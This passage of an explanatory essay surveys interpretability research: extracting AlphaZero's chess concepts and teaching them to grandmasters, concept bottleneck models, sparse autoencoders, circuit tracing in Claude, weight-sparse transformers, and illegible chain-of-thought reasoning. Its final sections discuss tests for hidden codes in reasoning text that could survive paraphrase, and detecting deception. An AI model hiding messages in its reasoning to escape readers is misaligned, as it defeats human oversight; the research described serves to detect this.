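| 2 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) works at step 1, where 0.9 is more than 0.3, but fails at step 2. The direction (0, 0, 1) fails at step 1. The direction (0, −1, 0) works at both steps, since −0.2 is more than −0.6 and −0.1 is more than −0.6. The concept would then be "keep the second neuron's value low", though we still wouldn't know what that means on the board.

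The problem is *convex*, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. But the layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 neurons, and one line of play gives far fewer conditions, so many directions will satisfy them all. To narrow the choice, they added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. They also reversed the inequality for defensive plans, in which the chosen line avoids something.

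The method assumes that AlphaZero stores concepts linearly, and Schut and colleagues accept that it will miss any that it doesn't.

### Filtering for novelty and teachability

Most directions found this way would be useless for teaching, because they represent ideas that every chess player knows or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then applied two filters.

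The first was *teachability*. For each concept, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which the same v scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20 percent of the test prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

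A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the first student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. It also got better at random positions, so some of what it learned was general skill.

This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the student had to be unfamiliar with the concept. By that explanation, the figure isn't the share of concepts that can't be taught.

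The second filter was *novelty*. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its v more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

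The same recordings gave them a reason to expect something new. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions in one of the two layers they searched, compared with 7,857 for the human games. In the other layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. This evidence is indirect because it compares games, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it in a game because it is too risky to calculate under time pressure.

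### Testing four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases:

1. The player looked for the best continuation in four prototypes of each concept.
2. The player saw the same positions again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player tried new prototypes of the same concepts.

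Schut and colleagues randomly divided the prototypes between the first and third phases. They never told the players which concept a position belonged to, or gave them names for the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
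| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(For the last player, the journal article prints 7 of 15. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, her doctoral thesis, gives 44 percent, which fits 7 of 16.)

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. One concept that a player seems to have learned involves a quiet move by White that improves a piece and creates a weakness to exploit much later. In one puzzle, the natural move is bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved to h6.

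The grandmaster had chosen the natural move but called the alternative "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's line. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved giving up material for space. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but rejected the right pawn advance in a later one because Black could try to keep the extra material. Schut concludes that the player probably didn't learn this concept.

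### How much the players learned

The average gain was 0.85 out of four puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. However, that error seems too small for the published counts. If the 13 concepts are treated as separate observations, the standard error must be at least 0.3. If each of the ten changes in score had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5 percent of the time. The evidence for some improvement is therefore moderate, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

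A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student networks had a control trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero lines before the final test, and no one tested the players on a concept they hadn't studied. The players may have learned only to look for the sort of strange move an engine would play. Schut acknowledges this possibility in her thesis but doubts the effect was large, since top players already work with engines all the time. She also notes that in the final phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

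Even if the players learned these concepts, nobody wrote them down. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would fit many chess moves. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. To get closer to a description, they linked AlphaZero's concepts to human ones that tend to occur in the same positions. The bishop concept was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. But the full graph of concepts contains 29 percent of all possible links, so a link doesn't narrow down a concept's meaning much.

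The experiment therefore did not produce a readable model, at least in the sense of one that a person could check against the original. It came closer to extending the reader's base vocabulary by example. This took only four worked positions per concept, but it was unreliable, because the players still missed more than half of the new puzzles after the lessons.

It is also unclear how different the concepts were from human ones. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". But Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero mostly combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, or applies them in positions where people wouldn't think to use them. It gives less weight to material than human players do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Players who already have words for space, material and king safety may only need to weigh these factors differently.

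The experiment transferred very little of AlphaZero's strength, and Schut and colleagues didn't measure whether the players' own results improved. The 13 concepts were about a tenth of those they had found in two layers, which make up less than a tenth of the network. Part of AlphaZero's advantage also comes from calculating more than a person can, which can't be taught.

### Only the teachable concepts were taught

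The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a teachability test. This filter made sense because grandmasters have little time to spare, but it limits what we can infer from the result about AlphaZero's concepts in general. If only one in fifty of those concepts could be taught, and the filter selected exactly the teachable ones, the experiment would have gone just as well.

The filter could also wrongly pass or reject a concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher, and Schut acknowledges that teaching a network may be quite different from teaching a person. Five of the 13 concepts passed the filter but still brought no improvement. The filter might also reject a concept that a person could understand from a good explanation, because the student network couldn't learn it from examples.

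The experiment gives some evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman model's internal activity, but almost none that they can learn everything from it. Schut writes that some of a model's knowledge may be "fundamentally inaccessible to humans", and nothing in her results counts against this.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more players or a control group. AlphaZero's code and the games from the study are proprietary, so Schut and colleagues couldn't share them. Anyone repeating the experiment would probably have to use something like Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) is a more recent attempt to explain play in both games through recurring patterns.

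People also learn from such programs without anyone extracting concepts for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that after superhuman programs appeared, human Go players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. The players needed only the programs' moves, not a readable model of how the programs worked. We can't tell from their improvement how closely their new ideas match what the programs compute.

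### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided having to put AlphaZero's concepts into words by teaching them through puzzles. That works when the learner is a grandmaster who can spot a pattern in four positions, but it makes a concept hard to discuss, check or pass on. Schut compares the concepts to the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, though "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth" give English speakers some idea of it.

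Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words in such cases. (Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies.) They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and they treat interpretability as a communication problem. Some new words would teach a machine a precise human concept, and others would name a machine's concept for people. They think a good word is general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

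They tried the idea on a language model with two new words. One lets the user control the length of the model's answers, and the other makes repeated answers more varied. Both words seem useful, but people already understand length and variety, so the demonstration is mainly about controlling a model. It doesn't show that someone can acquire a concept humans don't already have by learning a word for it.

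A word also needs a definition, or at least enough examples for people to agree on when it applies. If the bishop concept had a name, a player who knew only the name would be no better at finding the move to g5. Chess would be a good place to test whether names help. One group of players could study the puzzles alone, a second could study them with a name and a short description, and a third could study random AlphaZero positions. If the second group did best on new puzzles and could also sort positions by concept, the description would have conveyed something that the examples alone did not.

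## Image and language models rebuilt from parts people can name

Some image classifiers, called *concept bottleneck models*, first estimate which named concepts from a list appear in a picture, then choose an answer from those estimates alone. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a bird classifier that looks for "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it answers "barn swallow".

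People or language models usually write the list in advance, and it may not suit the task. Lists that language models wrote for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which no camera can record. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead take the concepts from a classifier that someone has already trained:

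1. A sparse autoencoder, explained below, splits the classifier's internal activity into separate features.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 compares ten pictures that strongly activate a feature with ten that don't, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the classifier's activity, and a final layer adds up the weighted concept scores to choose an answer.

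Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table compares the results with those of the original models.

| Task | Original model | Five concepts | Best earlier method, five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
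| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The performance gap is therefore between three and seven percentage points. De Santis told MIT News that black-box models still outperform his.

In the paper, five concepts is an average, though MIT News describes it as a limit on each prediction. For each picture and each possible answer, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95 percent of the total contribution to that answer's score. If six concepts contribute 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, the count is four, because the first four cover 95 percent. Some predictions need more than five concepts, and the remaining 5 percent can come from many small contributions.

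### When the names don't matter

A good score doesn't prove that the model's predictions depend on what the named concepts mean. If the list of concepts is long enough, the final layer can recover most of the original model's accuracy even when random words replace them, because hundreds of scores together preserve most of the original model's activity. Researchers call this *information leakage*.

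De Santis and colleagues compared real concepts with random words on the bird pictures. Real concepts gave better accuracy at three to five per prediction, but at ten or more the two were about equally accurate. Under one earlier method, random words nearly matched the original even at one or two per prediction. That method marked each concept only in pictures of certain species, so a layer that learned the concept had more or less learned the species.

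Allowing more concepts narrows the gap but makes their names less meaningful, so the higher score is weaker evidence of a successful conversion. Even under the strict limit, classifiers built on random words still score far above chance, which shows that some leakage remains.

We can't tell what causes the remaining gap. The original may rely on distinctions that GPT-4.1 couldn't name, GPT-4.1 may have marked some pictures wrongly, or five concepts may be too few. *AnyBottle* (2026) tries to use fewer concepts by adding them one at a time, choosing each to correct the current failures, and using fewer on easy inputs than on hard ones. Across eight image and text data sets, its accuracy stayed close to the original's with fewer concepts than comparable methods needed.

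In all these models, as in Rudin's networks that compare birds with typical examples, only the last step becomes readable. The original network still turns pixels into concept scores, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that this part remains a black box. The readable step can help people correct errors. In one case, the model mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept's score to zero corrected the answer.

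### Splitting activity into sparse features

Language models don't choose from a short list of answers, so researchers have mostly tried to make their inner steps readable. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these patterns. It is a small network that translates a layer's activity a, with one number per neuron, into a longer list h, most of which is zero, and then back into an approximation â:

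h = ReLU(E(a − b) + e)

â = Dh + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and e. Each entry of h is the strength of one *sparse feature*, a direction in the network's activity that is active on few inputs and that people can often name. The columns of D are those directions. Training minimises the average of:

(a₁ − â₁)² + … + (aₙ − âₙ)² + λ(h₁ + … + hₘ)

The squares measure the reconstruction error. The second part penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily.

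Suppose two neurons represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activity is (−1, 1.74). The second feature alone, at strength 2, produces this activity. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 also produce it, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature.

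The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate a feature's strength, even when it has found the right direction. For example, if λ is 0.1, reducing the strength from 2 to 1.95 lowers the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 in squared error. Newer designs reduce this problem, but none of them rebuilds a large model's activity exactly.

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features to make the activity of one layer of GPT-4 readable. When they replaced that layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The rest of the network was unchanged, so the drop in performance came from errors in reconstructing a single layer.

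### Running a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further and replaced a component in every layer that had one. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process the information at each token. The researchers at Anthropic replaced the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what an MLP layer will produce from what goes in. A feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

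ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·h(1) + D(2→ℓ)·h(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·h(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of layer ℓ, and h(1) to h(ℓ) are the features at layers 1 to ℓ. Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus this penalty for each feature:

λ · tanh(c · (length of the feature's output weights) · (its strength))

The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately strong one. The penalty therefore roughly measures how many features are active.

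The replacement model processes text as the original network does, but uses the transcoders' predicted outputs in place of the MLP layers' own. The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
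| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The 18-layer replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The original was right on all of these prompts and the replacement on half, but this comparison favours the original because the prompts were chosen from those it completed correctly.

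This is a harder test than the one on GPT-4, since errors in early layers affect all later layers. The two results use different models and measures, so we can't calculate how much the methods improved between them. In the Anthropic study, larger transcoders had lower errors, and the cross-layer design matched the original model more often than separate transcoders for each layer did. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

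The replacement is much larger than the claim allows. Ten million features over 17 MLP layers is nearly 600,000 per layer, while a layer in a small model typically has thousands of neurons. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to having too few features to cover all the knowledge the model may contain. Some of the extra size may be unavoidable, since a readable model must also store all the facts that the original stores.

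### One prompt at a time

Because the full replacement model is so inaccurate, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version, the local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that a full replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions throughout, while a local one adds each reconstruction's error back in, which restores the original MLP outputs.

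The local version gives exactly the same output as the original, but we can't use this to judge how good the features are. Each prompt needs its own corrections. If we count them as part of the readable model, it starts to resemble the lookup table, with an extra entry for each input.

For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influence which others and, eventually, the next token. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the least influential nodes. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the trade-off looks like this:

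| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than from unexplained errors or removed nodes. A graph with 27 nodes is fairly easy to read, but it describes only one token of one reply and leaves over 40 percent of that input unaccounted for.

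The graphs also leave out why the model attends to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph mostly traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention layers.

Another risk is that the rebuilt model gets the same output by a different mechanism. In one example, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two concepts reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, since one feature can write to all later layers. This makes the graph easier to read but hides the mutual reinforcement, which the original model may use.

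The researchers checked the mechanism by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs may therefore describe a few neighbouring steps correctly but get a long chain of them wrong.

Addition is a useful test case because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some features that estimate the size of the answer and others that compute its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in two-digit addition, whereas five frequencies were enough to describe the small network for modular addition. People can understand most of these features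 individually, but a description with thousands of parts is not much shorter than a table of all 10,000 answers.

### What a label leaves out

A person or a language model usually names a feature by looking at text that activates it strongly. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a now-common way to score these names. Using only the name, a second language model predicts how active the feature will be on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Ameisen and colleagues also used language models to score their features, and larger transcoders scored higher.

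A high score means that the name predicts when a feature is active, at least on the test text. It doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the feature. A name that is too broad or too narrow can also score well if the test text contains few unusual cases.

The researchers found mistakes of this kind in addition, where they could check a feature on every possible sum. From ordinary examples, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They say labels must be much less reliable for something like the many degrees of refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases.

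Features can also be narrower than their names. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but each applied only in certain contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers also describe features with exceptions, such as one for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

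De Santis and colleagues treat a name as "only a hypothesis" about what a feature does, so they train a new layer to match GPT-4.1's judgements of whether the named concept is present, instead of using the autoencoder's features directly. In effect, this tests whether the name is good enough to replace the feature. On new pictures, the layer ranked a random picture with the concept above one without it about 90 percent of the time for birds and 81 percent for skin lesions. GPT-4.1 also supplied the correct answers for this test, so the test could miss mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes consistently.

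A stricter test for language models would be to run the model with each feature's strength replaced by a value that someone works out from the feature's description alone. If performance held up, we would know that the descriptions contain the information the model needs. A label like "legal language" would probably fail because it doesn't specify the feature's exact strength or how to treat borderline cases.

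### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model that is readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

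The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall performance. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

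The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections and is about as readable as a short program. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from that position. This value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

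Another circuit determines whether to close one or two square brackets at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. In an invented example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among 10. As predicted, the model often failed to close both brackets of a long nested list. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

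This is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, since they used it to predict a failure that no one had observed. But they worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit also has many connections to parts of the network that this task doesn't need. The researchers doubt they could have traced it without already knowing which task to look for.

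Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to read and more capable. But Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect models of this kind to ever match the leading ones.

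The extra computing power doesn't have to make a sparse model's description longer, because most of that power may go into multiplying by zero. If a sparse model has 1,000 times as many weights as a dense one but only one in 1,000 is nonzero, both have the same number of nonzero weights. Recording the position of each nonzero weight in the sparse model takes about 11 extra bits. On this rough estimate, a sparse model could meet the claim's size requirement but be far too expensive to train.

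*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models, far more than in dense models. However, the weights' combined effect may still be hard to follow.

None of this converts an existing model. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with simple translations, called *bridges*, between their activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's neuron for quotation mark type and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where it would have written a double one. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models. They show that the sparse and dense models share some concepts, but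 not that one could replace the other.

### What a model can put into words

Language models produce words, so perhaps they already represent some of their concepts in a form close to ours. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for these representations in several of Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how small changes in the activity at one layer affect what the model might say, now or later in the text. For each layer they computed:

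J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of earlier and later positions. Combining J with the table the model uses to turn its final activity into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If the activity at some layer points strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to say "spider" if an occasion arises, even if it is not about to say it.

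When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step.

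Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in a layer's activity. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activity captured by these directions the *J-space*. It can strongly affect the model's answers despite its small share of the variance. When they split the representations of intermediate concepts into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it, swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61 percent of prompts. Swapping the outside part changed it on 28 percent, or 6 percent when they kept the change from re-entering the J-space.

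To find out what the rest of the activity does, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Request | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
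| Does the passage switch languages? (It contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The model therefore doesn't use the nameable concept "Spanish" to write Spanish. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. If someone asks how long the lines are, the number appears there, and changing it changes the model's answer.

Suppressing the most active J-space directions produced the same division. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But suppressing those directions in enough layers reduced its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero. A readable model built only from these concepts would probably include many of the original's reasoning steps but little of what the original uses to write sentences.

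A concept can lie outside the J-space and still be familiar to humans. Much of what Gurnee and colleagues found there is syntax and bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers have words for. The method also covers only concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Even inside the J-space, a list such as "spider, legs, eight" shows which concepts are active but not how they are connected. At some positions the top words made no sense to the researchers, who couldn't tell whether they were seeing noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful that they had failed to recognise.

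### Disagreement about full reverse-engineering

Neel Nanda, who led the work of rewriting the modular addition network as a formula, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he said he no longer expected researchers to fully reverse-engineer large models. In an essay that May, he argued that interpretability is unlikely to become reliable enough to show that an advanced model isn't deceptive. The available tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers can't tell whether what they have missed matters. Finding a mechanism is also much easier than showing that no other mechanism exists.

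Nanda's team also had practical reasons. In March 2025 it reported that detectors built from sparse features were worse than simple linear probes at recognising harmful requests, and it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. He still thinks partial understanding is useful, for example as one safeguard among several. On Neuronpedia, Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because both study mechanisms that emerged without anyone designing them. Biologists learn a lot about organisms without writing out a complete equivalent of one.

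Gao and colleagues say their ultimate goal is still to fully understand a model's computations. They hope to train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to find circuits in them that recur in larger dense models. If that proves too expensive, they suggest training a sparse counterpart for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

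Much of the disagreement is about whether better tools will keep reducing the unexplained part. Ameisen and colleagues found evidence for both sides. As they added features to their transcoders, reconstruction errors fell and the features became easier to interpret. But local replacements built from larger transcoders matched the original model's responses to changes slightly less faithfully, so a replacement can evidently get better at reproducing a model's activity without getting closer to its mechanism.

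Nanda's doubts are mainly about what researchers can find and verify. Even if he is right, a complete readable model might exist. The unexplained activity doesn't rule one out, because it may reflect the limits of describing a model with sparse features. But nobody has yet produced a complete readable version of even a small general-purpose language model, so the hope that one exists is based mostly on success with isolated circuits and much simpler networks.

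## Reasoning text that departs from ordinary English

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text could make part of the conversion unnecessary by explaining how the model got its answer, but only if people can read it and the answer depends on it. Even then, it explains only one answer at a time.

Researchers call this intermediate text a *chain of thought*, and a model trained to produce it a *reasoning model*. Much of the training uses questions whose answers a program can check. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In simplified form, the attempt's score is:

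score = r − (average r of all attempts at the question)

Training then makes every token in the attempt more likely if the score is positive, and less likely if negative. Suppose two of five attempts are right. The average is 0.4, so the right attempts score 0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. If a right attempt contains a stray Chinese word or a meaningless string, training makes that word or string more likely too.

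In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) observe that such training optimises the text largely for a correct final answer. The model starts out writing ordinary language because it learned from human text, but this reward does nothing to keep its writing that way. If developers also penalise length, the model gets a higher reward by dropping words that only a human reader needs.

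*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used an AI judge to check the reasoning of 14 reasoning models for meaningless text. All except Anthropic's Claude models produced illegible reasoning, though the other models' final answers were readable. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 percent. But when Jose sampled many answers to the same questions, legibility and accuracy were unrelated.

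Switching between languages is a milder departure. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models do this more on harder tasks. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that training on final answers is the main trigger for mixing English and Chinese, and that models allowed to mix the two did significantly better on a maths test than models restricted to one. The benefit may be small in other settings: *x1* (2026) reports a net gain on one multilingual maths test of 0.26 percent for answers with more mixing and 0.21 percent for answers with less.

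Someone who knows both languages can still read mixed text, so it doesn't require any alien concepts. The restriction also changes what the model writes, rather than translating the text afterwards. The lower scores therefore don't show that English can't express the same reasoning.

### Three explanations for odd text

The odd text may carry information that the model uses later. It may be a by-product that training never removed. Or it may help only by giving the model more computation, since the network does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token and can do more before answering if there are more tokens. These explanations predict different results when someone changes the text:

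| Change | Carries information | By-product | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it in plain English | Accuracy falls if the paraphrase misses the information | No effect | No effect if the length stays the same |
| Delete it | Accuracy falls | No effect | Accuracy falls |
| Replace it with equally many dots | Accuracy falls | No effect | No effect |

Jose's deletion result seems to be evidence against the by-product explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other two is right. Deletion also leaves gaps, which may lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to what was deleted. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* found that training a model on reasoning with 20 percent of the words missing lowered its accuracy considerably, whether the text was the original or a paraphrase. The drop therefore probably didn't come from breaking a hidden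 code.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* gives better evidence that departures from ordinary English can be a by-product. The researchers trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. In runs with settings that made word choice unusually random, the models began to insert fragments of code and text in several writing systems into their reasoning, while accuracy on grade-school problems stayed stable or rose.

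In one example problem, Carrie wants an $800 phone, gets $240 for her old one and earns $80 a week. The model wrote 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7, with long strings of nonsense in between. The solution is still complete if the nonsense is deleted. The researchers found the necessary steps in plain language in nearly all such cases.

The researchers had also hoped that limiting the length of responses would produce a dense but useful shorthand, but this mostly didn't work. With a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned to hit the length exactly and guess the answer. When they lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent. The models were small and their training was rather artificial, so the results don't rule out a useful shorthand in larger models.

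### Translating the reasoning

To test whether a model's reasoning text can be made readable at similar performance and size, we can translate it into plain English, let the model continue from the translation, and compare accuracy and length with the original. The network that writes the text stays as unreadable as before, so size here means the number of tokens per answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test for hidden messages in a model's reasoning. The researchers paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue. If the exact wording had contained a hidden message, a partial paraphrase should have destroyed it and forced the model to start again. But on most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often when the researchers paraphrased more of the reasoning.

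Anthropic ran the closest test for a reasoning model. The researchers had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct solutions that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for maths problems. They trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. When tested on new problems, both copies wrote their own reasoning and had very similar accuracy. When the researchers paraphrased the text in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent, accuracy was slightly lower, especially for small models.

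The researchers avoided paraphrasing while the model was working because interruptions alone harm its performance. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, even with no rewording, lowered accuracy by 7 percent. Training on the paraphrases avoids these interruptions, but the newly trained model might learn a code that survived paraphrasing in altered form. For instance, if numbered lists had a hidden meaning and the paraphraser always turned them into bullet points, the bullet points would have that meaning instead. The researchers tried to prevent this by standardising the style and sampling the paraphrases randomly.

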